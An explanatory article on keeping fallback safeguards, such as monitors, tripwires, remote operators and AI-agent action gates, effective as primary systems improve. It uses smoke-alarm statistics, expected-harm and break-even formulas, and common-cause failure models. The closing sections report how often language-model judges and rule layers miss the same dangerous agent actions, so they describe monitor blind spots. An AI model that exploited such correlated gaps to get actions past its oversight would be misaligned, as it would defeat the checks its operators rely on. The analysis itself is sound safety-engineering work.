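# Keeping Fallback Safeguards Effective as Primary AI Systems Improve

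## What a fallback layer is and how one is lost

A fallback layer is a safeguard that prevents or limits harm when the primary system, the one that normally does the job, fails. The fallback may be a remote operator or a roadside-stop rule for an automated driver, or a second model that checks the actions of an AI agent that writes code or pays invoices. Aviation, medicine and the chemical industry used fallback layers long before machine learning, and much of the vocabulary comes from those fields.

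Fallbacks become harder to maintain as primary systems improve. When the primary fails every day, the fallback is used daily and everyone can see its purpose. If failures are several years apart, the fallback costs about as much but appears to do nothing, so people stop practising with it, cut its budget, or propose removing it. How much danger this adds depends on several quantities that people often conflate when they talk about "backup".

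### The smoke alarm as an example

In a home, the primary system against fire is ordinary care, such as watching the pan and keeping the heater away from the curtains. The smoke alarm is the fallback. A demand is an occasion when the primary system has failed and the household needs the fallback. Here, that means a fire large enough to set off the alarm.

The primary failure rate, p, is the probability that the primary fails on a given task. If the task is getting through a year at home without an accidental fire, p is around 3%, the share of households that reported one in the previous twelve months in the US Consumer Product Safety Commission's *Survey on Use and Functionality of Smoke and Carbon Monoxide Alarms* (2024). Interviewers for the survey visited homes and tested the alarms.

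The conditional miss rate, q, is the probability that the fallback fails, given that the primary has failed. *Smoke Alarms in U.S. Home Fires* (Ahrens, 2019) used fire department records and found that alarms operated in 88% of the reported fires that were large enough to trigger them, which puts q for smoke alarms at about 12%. It was 6% for alarms wired to the mains and 19% for alarms on batteries alone. These figures leave out the many small fires that nobody reports. They also count an alarm as a success once it sounds, whether or not anyone responds. In English fire statistics that Ahrens cites, alarms operated but did not raise the alarm in 11–12% of dwelling fires, sometimes because nobody was in earshot or the occupants did not respond. If the fallback includes the person who has to hear the alarm and respond, q is higher than 12%.

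A spurious activation occurs when the fallback acts even though the primary has not failed. In the CPSC survey, 42% of households with smoke alarms had heard one go off without a fire in the past year, and most blamed cooking. A more sensitive alarm will usually miss fewer fires but react more often to cooking smoke. Ahrens describes a test, due to take effect in 2020, that requires an alarm to resist cooking smoke and still sound within three minutes when polyurethane foam burns.

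Engineers would call the smoke alarm a low-demand safeguard. Intertek's *How End-Product Applications and Standard Requirements Determine Functional Safety* (2026) explains that under IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, a safety function is in low-demand mode if it acts only on demand and demands come no more than once a year. The engineering counterpart of q is the average probability of failure on demand. exida's *Mode (Low Demand)* multiplies this probability by the demand rate when calculating how often the unwanted event happens despite the safeguard.

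At 3% a year, a household would average more than thirty years between fires, so the owner learns almost nothing about the alarm's condition from use alone. A third of households with smoke alarms told the CPSC interviewers that they never test them. About a quarter of those gave as a reason that the alarm goes off now and then anyway. Burnt toast does test an alarm crudely, but 16% of households that believed all their alarms worked had at least one that failed when the interviewer first tried it.

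### Four kinds of fallback

Most fallbacks on AI systems and automated vehicles belong to one of four kinds, though a single installation often combines several.

| Kind | What it detects | What it does | How fast it must act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitor: a person, rule set or model that watches the primary's inputs, reasoning or actions | Signs that the primary is failing | Raises an alert, or blocks an action until someone has reviewed it | Before the action takes effect, if it is to prevent harm; later review can only limit harm |
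| Tripwire: a threshold fixed in advance | A measured quantity crossing the threshold | Triggers a fixed response, such as a shutdown | Within the time the quantity takes to go from the threshold to the danger point, often seconds |
| Operator, on site or remote | Trouble the operator notices or the primary flags | Judges the case, then answers a question or takes over | Seconds for a driver at the wheel; longer for a remote operator, provided the primary can wait safely |
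| Conservative fallback policy: a simpler, more cautious way of acting | Usually nothing itself; it starts on a signal from elsewhere | Slows, pulls over, stops or refuses | At once, with whatever equipment still works |

Suppose a driverless car loses track of its position. A monitor compares the sensors and detects that their readings conflict. If the conflict exceeds a set limit, a tripwire issues a command, a conservative policy brings the car to the kerb, and a remote operator then works out how to get it moving again. Each step takes time, and the fallback works only if detection, decision and action are all complete before the failure does harm. Even a perfectly accurate monitor is useless if its warning comes too late.

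House fires have the same kind of deadline. A fact sheet from the Orange County Fire Authority in California warns that people may have less than two minutes to get outside once the alarm sounds. The alarm is a tripwire with a very simple response, and the rest of the fallback depends on a person who may be asleep when it goes off.

### Layers with holes

Safety engineers seldom rely on one fallback. They use several layers of protection so that one failure does not by itself cause harm, an approach called defence in depth. The nuclear industry has developed this idea most formally. *Defence in Depth in Nuclear Safety* (1996), written by an advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency, sets out five levels, each of which comes into play when the one before it fails. Sound design and construction should prevent abnormal operation. If they don't, control and protection systems bring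 the plant back within limits. Dedicated safety systems deal with the accidents the designers planned for, and accident management deals with worse ones. Emergency response outside the site limits the harm from any radioactive material that escapes. The advisory group calls the independence of the levels a key element. It also states that having several layers does not justify running the plant with one of them missing.

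The best-known picture of defence in depth comes from James Reason, a British psychologist who studied human error. *Human error* (Reason, 2000) compares each layer to a slice of Swiss cheese. Every slice has holes, and an accident happens when the holes in many slices line up for a moment and let a hazard through. According to *Good and bad reasons* (Larouzee and Le Coze, 2020), the nuclear engineer John Wreathall drew overlapping planes in 1987, Reason added the holes, and Rob Lee, an Australian air-safety investigator, later suggested the cheese.

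Reason attributes holes to active failures and latent conditions. Active failures are unsafe acts by people in direct contact with the system, and their effect is usually short-lived. Latent conditions, such as understaffing and untrustworthy alarms, come from decisions by designers, managers and writers of procedures, and can lie dormant for years before a local trigger exposes them. A decayed fallback is a latent condition. Reason points out that people can find and repair latent conditions before an accident, which is much harder with active failures.

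The Swiss cheese picture leaves out two things that matter for fallbacks. The first is lasting change over time. Reason's text describes the holes as "continually opening, shutting, and shifting", but the drawing shows them as fixed. The usual reading treats their movement as random. *The Swiss cheese model of safety incidents* (Perneger, 2005), for example, summarises the model as holes that open and close at random. Random movement would leave q the same on average from one year to the next, but the holes in an idle fallback may grow steadily. The second omission is any connection between the size of one slice's holes and the quality of another slice. A fallback's holes may grow *because* the slice in front has improved and left the fallback with less to do.

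The other gap is that holes can line up for a common reason. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson (quoted by Larouzee and Le Coze) objects that the model assumes independent barriers. Fires, floods and earthquakes violate that assumption because, as the IAEA group notes, they can both start an accident and disable the means of coping with it. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers ten layers that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together one time in ten billion if they are independent, but one time in ten if they always fail in the same conditions.

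Reason said he never intended the Swiss cheese model to be a scientific model that an experiment could refute, and Larouzee and Le Coze defend it as a picture that engineers, managers and regulators can share. That defence seems fair, but it means that nobody should read a failure probability off the drawing.

### Atrophy, underfunding, removal and harder failures

A fallback can be lost in three ways. In atrophy, q rises because people seldom use, practise or update the fallback, so it is still in place but works less well. Underfunding leaves the fallback with too few parts to meet demand, though each part works as well as ever. The shortage often stays hidden until many demands arrive together, as when a blackout in San Francisco set off a surge of help requests from driverless cars. In removal, someone decides to take the fallback away, and q becomes 1.

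Smoke alarms can be lost through both atrophy and removal, and the two can be hard to tell apart from outside. Firefighters in Dallas went back to homes where alarms with long-life batteries had been installed between 2001 and 2010. Ahrens reports that 12% of the alarms in their second year had disappeared and another 4% were in place but dead. In the sixth-year group, 29% had disappeared and 44% were in place but dead. The groups were in different homes, so these figures don't follow the same alarms over time. Someone counting alarms on ceilings would have concluded that 71% of the sixth-year group still provided protection, when only 27% did.

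Many of the alarms that were present but didn't work are cases of removal rather than atrophy. Ahrens reports that, when alarms failed in fires that should have triggered them, a missing or disconnected battery accounted for 43% of the failures and a dead battery for 25%. Somebody who pulls out a battery to stop the noise has removed the fallback, even though the alarm is still in place. Atrophy can also lead to removal. Of nine households that told the CPSC interviewers they had taken out the batteries, six had done so because the batteries no longer worked, and one had meant to put in new ones and forgot.

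Large organisations remove safeguards too, sometimes during an emergency or a test. Reason recounts that the operators at Chernobyl broke plant procedures and switched off a series of safety systems that had not decayed.

In a fourth situation, which people often mistake for atrophy, the fallback is unchanged but the remaining failures are harder to catch. Suppose a primary fails 100 times in a million tasks. Ninety of the failures are easy to catch, and the fallback misses 10% of them. The other ten are hard, and it misses half. It misses 9 + 5 = 14 in all, so the conditional miss rate, q, is 14%. The developers then improve the primary and eliminate eighty of the easy failures. The fallback now misses 1 + 5 = 6 of the remaining twenty, so q is 30%. The conditional miss rate has more than doubled without any change in the fallback, while the number of failures that get through has fallen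 from fourteen to six.

Retesting the fallback on old failures distinguishes atrophy from harder failures and underfunding. A fallback that has atrophied will miss more of the old failures than it used to. One that faces harder failures will catch the old ones as well as ever but miss the new ones. An underfunded fallback will handle the old failures one at a time but fail when many arrive at once. The diagnosis matters because the remedies differ. Drills do nothing for a fallback that is too small, and more staff will not help if none of them can recognise the new failures.

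### Three invented cases

In a hypothetical hospital, a robot fills prescriptions and a pharmacist checks each tray. Over five years, the robot's errors fall from one in 1,000 trays to one in 20,000, and the share of errors she catches falls from 90% to 60%. Her manager suspects that she has grown careless and books a refresher course. Over several weeks, a colleague slips some of the old errors into her trays without telling her, and she catches 90% of them. Her skill has not faded. Her catch rate fell because the robot no longer confuses boxes of different colours, and the errors that remain involve tablets that look identical. She needs a better instrument to detect these errors, and the refresher course would not help.

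A company runs 200 pavement robots with four remote operators. Each robot sends a help request every two hours, which makes 100 requests an hour, and each request takes a minute to answer. The company grows to 2,000 robots and improves them until each sends a request only once every twenty hours. The total is still 100 an hour, so the company keeps its four operators. Then snow strands half the fleet within a few minutes. The stranded robots send 1,000 requests, and the last robot waits more than four hours for help. Half of the old fleet would have sent only 100 requests, which four operators could clear in 25 minutes. The operators are now underfunded as a fallback, even though nobody cut their budget and their average workload stayed the same.

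Suppose an AI agent pays a firm's invoices, and a tripwire holds any payment above $10,000 to a new supplier until a person approves it. After a year in which every held payment turns out to be legitimate, the finance manager raises the limit to $1 million. The rule still runs, and the audit report lists it as active. But if the firm's invoices never reach $1 million, the manager has effectively removed the rule and should have to defend the change as a removal. Now suppose the limit stays at $10,000, but the firm moves its payments to a new platform and forgets to connect the rule. If last year's suspicious payments were sent through the new platform, they would pass without a hold. This is atrophy, because the rule stayed the same while the business around it changed. Nobody had reason to notice, since a rule that rarely catches anything looks the same when it is disconnected.

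## What a fallback is worth as the primary fails less often

Whether a decayed fallback leaves people worse off depends on how much the primary has improved in the meantime. To compare the two, let N be the number of tasks and H the average harm from one uncaught failure. The primary fails on N × p tasks on average. The fallback misses a share q of those failures, so N × p × q of them get through, and each does harm H:

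expected harm = N × p × q × H

The formula holds even if failures come in clusters, because averages can be added whether or not the tasks are related. It assumes that a caught failure does no harm, and it leaves out harm from misuse or from a system working as intended.

*Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems* (Srivastava and Sah, 2026) proves the same result for a single decision. It multiplies the probability of failure by the probability that a failure leads to harm and by the average severity of that harm. The proof assumes that the failure probability does not depend on how much of the work is automated. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) drops that assumption and defines every factor for the system as deployed, with its tools, permissions and safeguards. Srivastava adds that each factor needs its own evidence. For q, that means tests on cases where the primary has already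 failed.

### How much atrophy can cancel

Suppose an automated primary system handles a million tasks a year and fails on 1 in 1,000, while its fallback misses 1% of the failures. Of the 1,000 failures a year, 10 get through. The developers then cut the failure rate to 1 in 10,000, but the fallback decays until it misses 20%. The primary system now fails only 100 times a year, but 20 of those failures get through, so expected harm has doubled.

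If the developers instead cut the failure rate a thousandfold, to 1 in a million, the system fails about once a year. Even if the fallback caught nothing (q = 1), only that one failure would get through, compared with ten before, so expected harm falls at least tenfold.

More generally, let p fall by a factor k while q rises from q₀ to q₁. If N and H stay the same,

new harm ÷ old harm = (q₁ ÷ q₀) ÷ k

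Because q₁ is at most 1, atrophy can cancel at most a factor of 1/q₀ of the primary's improvement. That limit is 100 for a fallback that used to miss 1% of failures, and about 8 for household smoke alarms, whose q is about 12%. Process engineers call 1/q₀ the risk reduction factor. In Primatech's *Layers of Protection Analysis*, for example, a safeguard that fails on 1 demand in 100 has a risk reduction factor of 100.

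The limit only compares harm now with harm before, which is a weak test. In the thousandfold case, a fallback that still missed only 1% of failures would let through one a century instead of one a year. The miss rate of a better fallback can also rise by a larger factor. A fallback that misses only 1 failure in 10,000 could decay enough to outweigh even a thousandfold improvement in the primary.

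A rise in q can come from a rational decision rather than carelessness. *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (Gan and Gan, 2026) models an organisation that uses an automated checker and decides how much to spend on keeping its human reviewers skilled. A better checker makes extra human skill less useful on ordinary days, so the organisation rationally spends less on it. In the paper's numerical illustration, an organisation with the least informative checker catches 86.8% of errors while the checker works and 75.0% when it first goes down. With the most informative checker, the figures are 99.3% and 21.5%. Routine misses fall almost twentyfold, but misses at the start of an outage roughly triple. Retraining begins at once, and the gap between the two organisations shrinks to six percentage points within ten periods. The organisation with the better checker also has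 lower expected costs overall, so letting human skill decline is the right choice on average.

While a primary still fails often, the quality of its fallback can matter more than anything else. *READY or Not* (2026), a study of AI agents in businesses, varied the assumed success rate of human review. Lowering it from 90% to 80% raised the average share of cases sent to reviewers by 23 percentage points and limited reliability to 77.5% for any policy that let the agent do some of the work. Of the 496 policies, 311 sent every case to a person, which amounts to not deploying the agent.

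### When the work or the stakes grow

Operators usually give a better primary more work, and often more important work. Suppose p falls a thousandfold, but the system gets a hundred times as many tasks and each uncaught failure does twenty times as much harm. Expected harm doubles even if the fallback stays as good as it was. If the fallback used to miss 1% of failures and now misses all of them, expected harm is 200 times what it was. To guarantee that harm falls whatever happens to q, p must fall by a factor greater than the growth in N times the growth in H, divided by q₀, which is 200,000 in this example.

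Growth in N and growth in H affect different people. A passenger in a driverless car cares about the risk of one trip, p × q × H, which stays the same when the fleet expands. An insurer or regulator must also consider the total. Even the total may fall if the new trips replace trips by human drivers who crash more often. Srivastava measures the harm from an AI failure against a stated alternative, such as how the work was done before.

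As H grows, every task becomes more dangerous. Srivastava and Sah leave open whether systems that are more automated take on higher-stakes work. The incentive seems clear enough, since few firms would let an agent make million-dollar payments if it often got small ones wrong.

### The break-even rule

A fallback costs money to run and does some harm of its own. Let c be its cost per task, f the rate of spurious activations per task, and h the harm from each one. Without the fallback, expected harm per task is p × H. With it, the total is p × q × H + c + f × h. The fallback is therefore worth keeping while

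p × (1 − q) × H > c + f × h

The left side is the harm the fallback prevents per task, and the right side is what the fallback costs per task. N drops out because both sides are per task, although c still falls as the number of tasks grows if it includes a share of a fixed expense such as a control room.

Take an automated fallback that costs $0.001 per task. It activates spuriously on 1 task in 10,000, at a cost of $10 each time, which adds another $0.001. It misses 10% of failures, and an uncaught failure costs $1 million. The break-even value of p is 0.002 ÷ 900,000, or about 2 in a billion. The answer depends heavily on H:

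| Harm per uncaught failure | Break-even failure rate of the primary |
|---|---|
| $100 | 1 in 45,000 |
| $10,000 | 1 in 4.5 million |
| $1 million | 1 in 450 million |
| $1 billion | 1 in 450 billion |

In the $1 million case, a fallback at break-even produces about 50,000 false alarms for every failure it catches. Anyone working with it would probably want to switch it off, even though it still covers its cost.

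Human review is much more expensive, so it stops being worth its cost sooner as the primary system improves. Srivastava and Sah imagine a lender that processes 1,000 credit applications a month with an AI system that fails on 3% of them. Each harmful failure costs $50,000. With little oversight, 85% of failures do harm, and human review lowers that share to 15%. Review costs $100,000 a month and prevents $1.05 million in losses, a net gain of $950,000. On their numbers, review breaks even at a failure rate of about 1 in 350. If the developers cut failures tenfold, to 0.3%, review would prevent $105,000 in losses and barely cover its cost. It might then lose money if reviewers also turned down some sound loans.

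Knowledge at Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports that reviewers need more pay to stay attentive when they almost never find anything, so the cost per task may rise as failures become rarer. Atrophy also raises the break-even point. If the $0.001 fallback decays until it misses 90% of failures, break-even rises ninefold, to 2 in 100 million. A manager who measures a neglected fallback may then conclude that it isn't worth keeping, when the better choice is to repair it. The calculation should therefore include a repaired fallback, with the cost of repair added to c.

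The operator can sometimes reduce misses by accepting more false alarms. In Gan and Gan's illustration, letting reviewers flag 20% of sound work instead of 5% raises the share of errors they catch at the start of an outage from 21.5% to 50.6%, with no extra training. Under the break-even rule, this is worthwhile if p × 0.291 × H exceeds 0.15 × h, where p is the share of work that contains an error, H is the harm from a missed error, and h is the harm from a false alarm. If 1 piece of work in 1,000 contains an error, a missed error must do at least 515 times as much harm as a false alarm.

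Factories have long used a simpler version of the rule. Michel Baudin (2017) recounts that the statistician W. Edwards Deming proposed it in 1986. A factory should inspect every incoming part if the share of defective parts exceeds the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of accepting a bad one, and otherwise inspect none. This is the break-even rule for an inspector who catches every bad part and never rejects a good one. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* lists among the rule's conditions that the factory tests each finished product before it leaves the area. A bad part therefore costs a repair, and the factory can estimate the defect rate by counting. An operator whose system fails once in a billion tasks sees too few failures to estimate the rate this way, and each failure could be fatal.

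The rule can also give different answers for different parts of a job. *The Stochastic Gap* (2026) calculates the cost of overseeing an AI agent for each decision. Acting alone has one cost, passing the decision to a person has a higher cost, and each error the agent makes alone adds a penalty. The agent should therefore ask for help whenever the chance of an error times the penalty exceeds the extra cost of a person. If a person costs $2 more and an error costs $1,000, the threshold is a 1 in 500 chance of error. An agent that has become reliable at routine invoices could pay those alone and still refer unusual ones to a person. However, the formula includes no cost for human mistakes, so it treats q as zero.

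### When adding a person makes results worse

Human oversight can also lower the quality of work that was already good. *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems* (Zanardelli, 2025) tests the common belief that adding a person is always the safe choice. It simulates a firm that assigns tasks to people, machines or both together. For each attempt, the simulation draws a performance score between 0 and 1 from a distribution that depends on who does the task and how hard it is.

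The model calculates the firm's utility by converting the score into output and multiplying that output by a margin, the share of its value that remains after costs. The margin is 0.4–0.6 for people, 0.7–0.9 for machines and 0.1–0.5 for both together, since the firm then pays for both. If the score falls too far short of 1, the model also subtracts an error cost proportional to the shortfall.

Much depends on how the two scores combine. Without what Zanardelli calls augmentation, the joint score is the average of the two. With moderate augmentation, the model multiplies the average by a factor between 1 and 2. With strong augmentation, it multiplies the better score instead. No score can exceed 1.

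Suppose a person scores 0.6 on a hard task and a machine scores 0.4, with margins of 0.5 for the person, 0.8 for the machine and 0.3 for the two together. Suppose also that the error cost is half the shortfall whenever the shortfall is 0.2 or more. With one of Zanardelli's two conversions from score to output, utility is 0.17 for the person alone and −0.08 for the machine alone. Averaging their scores gives a utility of −0.10, the worst result. Strong augmentation with a factor of 1.5 raises the joint score to 0.9, which avoids the error cost and gives the best result, 0.29.

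The full simulations, which cover 86.4 million task executions, show the same pattern. On hard tasks in the first experiment, combining people and machines without augmentation gave the lowest average utility, which was below zero, and combining them with it gave the highest. Zanardelli then made the machines better than people at every level of difficulty. When errors carried a high penalty, the augmented combination still did best on hard tasks. Machines alone tended to do best on easy and medium tasks. How people and machines worked together mattered more than the size of the augmentation factor.

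All of this evidence is simulated, and the bad result for unaugmented teams follows closely from the assumptions. An average cannot beat the better of two scores, and a team's starting margin is below the machine's in every setup and below the person's in 93% of them. The human and machine rows also seem to be swapped in the table of input distributions, so anyone rebuilding the model should check them.

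Averaging is also a poor description of most fallbacks. A pharmacist who leaves the robot's correct trays alone does not lower its score on those trays. Averaging better describes a reviewer who edits everything, including work that was already right. Such a reviewer has a high f in the break-even rule, and the needless edits can do more harm than catching errors does good.

### Does a better primary make the fallback pointless?

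The case for removal runs roughly as follows:

1. The primary fails less and less often, while the fallback costs as much as ever.
2. An uncaught failure does the same harm as before.
3. The fallback fails independently of the primary.
4. The operator knows the primary's failure rate.
5. Average harm is the right measure of the danger.
6. So the fallback will eventually cost more than it saves, and the operator should then remove it.

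If p keeps falling and nothing else changes, the fallback's benefit must eventually drop below any fixed cost. But those premises may not hold for a particular system when someone proposes removing its fallback.

The premise that H stays fixed is the easiest to check. If p falls a hundredfold and H rises a hundredfold, the fallback prevents as much harm per task as before. H can rise even when the job looks the same. Srivastava and Sah note that an AI agent's failures may compound over several actions before anyone detects them. An operator can limit H by restricting what the system may do, for example by setting a maximum payment. Srivastava requires a mechanism outside the model to enforce such limits, so that a confused model's output cannot bypass them.

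People often estimate q by testing the fallback separately, which is accurate only if its failures are independent of the primary's. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (2026) combines a person who misses 20% of hazards with an AI that misses 40%, and multiplies the two rates to get a joint miss rate of 8%. But if the AI misses every hazard that the person misses, the joint rate is 20% and the AI adds nothing. The expected-harm formula gives the right answer in both cases if q is measured on cases the primary got wrong. A fallback that tends to fail in the same cases as the primary prevents little harm, which weakens the case for keeping it but strengthens the case for replacing it with a different one.

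The operator's estimate of p is much less reliable. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) points out that a calculated probability is only as reliable as the argument behind it. Suppose a report puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion, but there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that its argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the reported figure.

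That correction would reverse the decision in the $1 million example. The supplier's claimed failure rate of one in a billion is below the break-even rate of about 2 in a billion, so the fallback would cost more than it saves. At one in a million, the same fallback prevents $0.90 of expected harm per task and costs a fifth of a cent. The operator cannot tell which rate is right from its own record, even after a million tasks without an accident.

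Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, uncertainty about it is more likely to mean the true probability is higher than lower, because almost any other value is higher. Their reasoning can still allow a fallback to be removed. A second, independent argument reduces the chance that both are flawed. If that chance is one in a million, the corrected failure rate in the example is about 2 in a billion, which is roughly break-even.

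Estimating p from a single accident is no better. In 2012, faulty software cost the trading firm Knight Capital $440 million in 45 minutes. Srivastava and Sah set that loss equal to p × 0.9 × $500 million and conclude that p was about 98% for each software release. But their formula gives the average loss per release over many releases, and $440 million was the loss from one. A firm whose releases failed once in 10,000 times could have had the same loss.

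Knight Capital also shows why average harm can be misleading. The loss nearly exhausted the firm's capital, and another company later acquired it. Suppose a firm with $1 million in capital runs 100 million tasks a year with the $0.001 fallback and a primary that actually fails once in a billion tasks. Including false alarms, the fallback costs $200,000 a year and prevents $90,000 of expected harm, so under the break-even rule the firm should remove it. But removing it would raise the annual chance of a failure that wipes out the firm's capital from 1% to roughly 10%. Many owners would pay the extra $110,000 a year to avoid that added risk.

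An average could still account for ruin if H were raised to include the future profits a ruined firm loses, as long as someone can put a figure on that loss. This is harder when the harm is many deaths or something irreversible. Srivastava separates average loss from loss under stress and in the worst cases, because a change can reduce the average without making the worst case less severe, as lowering p does.

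Setting H extremely high creates a different problem, because as H grows without limit, the break-even p goes to zero and no fallback could ever be removed. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) draws on the *Challenger* space shuttle disaster to defend the principle that a big enough possible disaster calls for action even at a low probability. It also considers the objection, known as Pascal's mugging, that this principle would let anyone block almost anything by claiming a sufficiently terrible outcome. It replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. That may be right about AI in general, but it doesn't help an operator whose primary fails only once in a billion tasks.

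An operator can set a minimum standard for the fallback without estimating the cost of a catastrophe. The operator decides how many failures the fallback must catch, then looks for the cheapest way to meet that requirement. Gan and Gan calculate the added cost for an organisation that bears the full harm of its errors and must catch at least half of them whenever its checker is unavailable. With the two less informative checkers, the requirement adds no cost, because the organisation would have kept enough skill anyway. With the most informative checker, it adds about 15% to total costs.

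## Whether the layers fail together

The chance that a primary and its fallback both fail is the primary's failure rate multiplied by q, the fallback's failure rate on cases where the primary fails. The fallback's overall failure rate can replace q only if the layers are independent, meaning that one layer's failure doesn't change the chance that the other fails. Two independent layers that each fail in 1% of cases fail together in 0.01%. Real layers may not be independent, because one event can disable both or the same cases can be hard for both.

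### Shared causes and the beta factor

Safety engineers use a number called the beta factor to account for failures with a shared cause. *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026), citing the IEC 61508 standard, defines it as the probability that, when one channel fails, a common cause makes the others fail too. A channel is one of several redundant devices that do the same job.

If two channels each miss 1% of demands and beta is 10%, a tenth of each channel's failures come from causes that defeat both. Shared causes therefore make both channels miss 0.1% of demands. Each channel's remaining failures, 0.9% of demands, are independent and coincide on 0.9% × 0.9% = 0.0081% of demands. In total, both channels miss about 0.11% of demands, eleven times the 0.01% expected if all failures were independent. If one channel is the fallback for the other, its q is about 11%, although it misses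 only 1% of demands when tested alone.

Nearly all of the joint failures come from the tenth of misses that have shared causes. Adding a third channel exposed to the same causes would lower the joint failure rate only from 0.108% to 0.100%. Halving the miss rate of both original channels would lower it to 0.052%. Reducing beta from 10% to 1%, without improving either channel, would lower it to 0.020%.

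Two layers might fail together because they share a power supply or a sensor, or because one event affects them both. A blackout, for example, can strand driverless cars and flood their remote operators with requests at the same moment. Engineers can sometimes find these causes by tracing what the layers have in common. It is harder to see why two layers with no common parts would fail together.

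### Programs that fail on the same inputs

In N-version programming, separate teams write the same program, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority answer. The method relies on the teams making different mistakes. Knight and Leveson tested this assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986).

Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification and were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to use simulated radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson accepted a program only after it passed 200 random tests, and they used different tests for each program so that a shared set would not filter out shared faults. They then ran all 27 on a million more tests and compared the results with those of a reference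 program that had already been through several million tests.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests, and all 27 were right on more than 99%. But on some tests, eight programs failed at once. Suppose each program had failed on 1% of the tests, which is worse than any of them did. If their failures had been independent, the chance of eight or more failing on the same test anywhere in a million tests would have been about 1 in 5,000.

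The experiment is a limited guide to professional software. Most of the student programmers had worked in computing for only a few months, and Knight and Leveson counted a failure if any of 241 results was wrong, although only one, the launch decision, was a true output. But these limits don't justify assuming that people who work separately will fail independently. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them the most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar.

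### Why hard cases are enough

Shared difficulty can make programs fail together even if they have no common fault. Suppose two programs never fail on the 98% of cases that are easy, and each independently fails on half of the 2% that are hard. Each program then fails on 1% of all cases. Both fail on a quarter of the hard cases, or 0.5% of all cases, which is fifty times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying their overall failure rates. If one program fails, the case must be hard, so the chance that the other also fails rises from 1% to 50%.

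Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee published the general result in 1985. For two programs written in the same way,

joint failure rate = (average failure rate)² + variance of difficulty

where the difficulty of a case is the probability that a program written that way fails on it. In the example, the two terms are 0.0001 and 0.0049. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* points out that the variance is difficult to estimate in practice. The model therefore explains why programs fail together but seldom predicts how often they will.

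Littlewood and Miller extended the model in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (1989) to programs built by different methods, whose hard cases may differ. A covariance, which measures how far the two methods' hard cases overlap, then replaces the variance. If only half of each program's hard cases are also hard for the other, the joint failure rate in the example falls from 0.5% to 0.25%. If no case is hard for both, the two programs never fail together, which is better than if they failed independently.

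The same reasoning explains why q rose from 14% to 30% in the earlier example, even though nobody had changed the fallback. The developers had fixed only easy failures, so hard cases made up a larger share of the failures that remained.

In that example, fewer failures got through in total, as always happens when an improvement only removes failures. But retraining a neural network can also add new ones. Suppose a driving system fails 100 times in a million miles and its safety monitor misses 10 of those failures. Retraining removes 80 failures that the monitor would have caught, but adds 5 that it cannot detect. The driving system now fails 25 times over the same distance, but 15 failures get past the monitor instead of 10.

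*Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors* (Terrosi, Bondavalli and Strigini, 2022) reports that improving a vehicle's machine-learning controller can make its safety monitor less effective. In the simulated tests, the controller drove and a separate monitor triggered emergency action when it detected a hazard. In some cases, further training made the controller's own behaviour safer but the vehicle as a whole less safe, which developers would record as progress if they tested only the controller.

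### Gates on the actions of AI agents

An AI agent with tools can delete a database or publish a password in one step, so developers often add gates that check each action before it runs. Yang measured how often different gates miss the same dangerous actions, using 1,119 labelled actions, of which 560 were dangerous enough to block.

One gate was a rule layer, a set of 174 text patterns with no AI model. The other four were language models used as judges: GPT-5.5 and three models from Anthropic's Claude family. Each gate could allow an action, warn about it, block it, or send it to a person for review. In the comparison below, a gate misses a dangerous action if it allows the action or only warns about it.

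| Pair of gates | Miss rates alone | Predicted joint miss rate | Observed joint miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rule layer and one judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

The underlying counts give q directly. One judge missed 59 dangerous actions. A second judge missed 29 of those 59, so its q as a fallback was 49%, almost five times its overall miss rate. The rule layer missed 7 of the 59, or 12%, close to its overall miss rate.

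Yang summarises such results as a number of "multiplication-equivalent layers". This is the number of independent layers, each with the typical miss rate of the actual ones, that would produce the observed joint miss rate:

number of layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(g)

where g is the geometric mean of the layers' own miss rates. For the two judges, ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105 is about 1.3. For the rule layer and a judge, g is 11.9% and the result is slightly above 2. A pair that scores 2 is as good as two independent layers. If both layers have the same miss rate, a score of 1 means that the second adds nothing. The minimum is higher when their miss rates differ, so Yang reports it beside each score.

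The results depend partly on how one counts "review" verdicts. GPT-5.5 returned "review" for 47 of the 560 dangerous actions, so its miss rate was 1.4% if reviews count as catches and 9.8% if they count as misses. The stricter count is right when nobody is available to review. On that count, pairs of judges scored 1.22–1.44, and the rule layer with one judge scored 1.86–2.09. All four judges together scored 1.65, so they were worth less than two independent layers.

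Using models from different companies made little difference. Yang added a judge from a third company, DeepSeek, on two of the three sets of actions. The DeepSeek and GPT-5.5 pair scored 1.26, within the range for pairs of Claude models.

### Why accuracy alone did not predict what a gate added

A buyer comparing gates would probably look at the share of dangerous actions each one misses by itself, and Yang tested whether that share predicts how much a gate helps when added to three judges. On the stricter count, the rule layer missed 13.9% of dangerous actions alone and an average judge missed 13.3%, but adding the rule layer produced 86 extra catches, while adding the fourth judge produced 22. These totals cover all four possible sets of three judges, so one action could count more than once.

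Improving the rule layer did not help the whole set of gates catch more dangerous actions. Adding a pack of rules for cloud computing cut the layer's miss rate from 13.9% to 11.1%, but the number of extra catches stayed at 86. Nearly all the dangerous actions that the pack newly caught were in one of the three sets, and all four judges had already caught every one of those. A developer who tested only the rule layer would have seen 20% fewer misses, even though the whole set of gates let through exactly the same actions as before.

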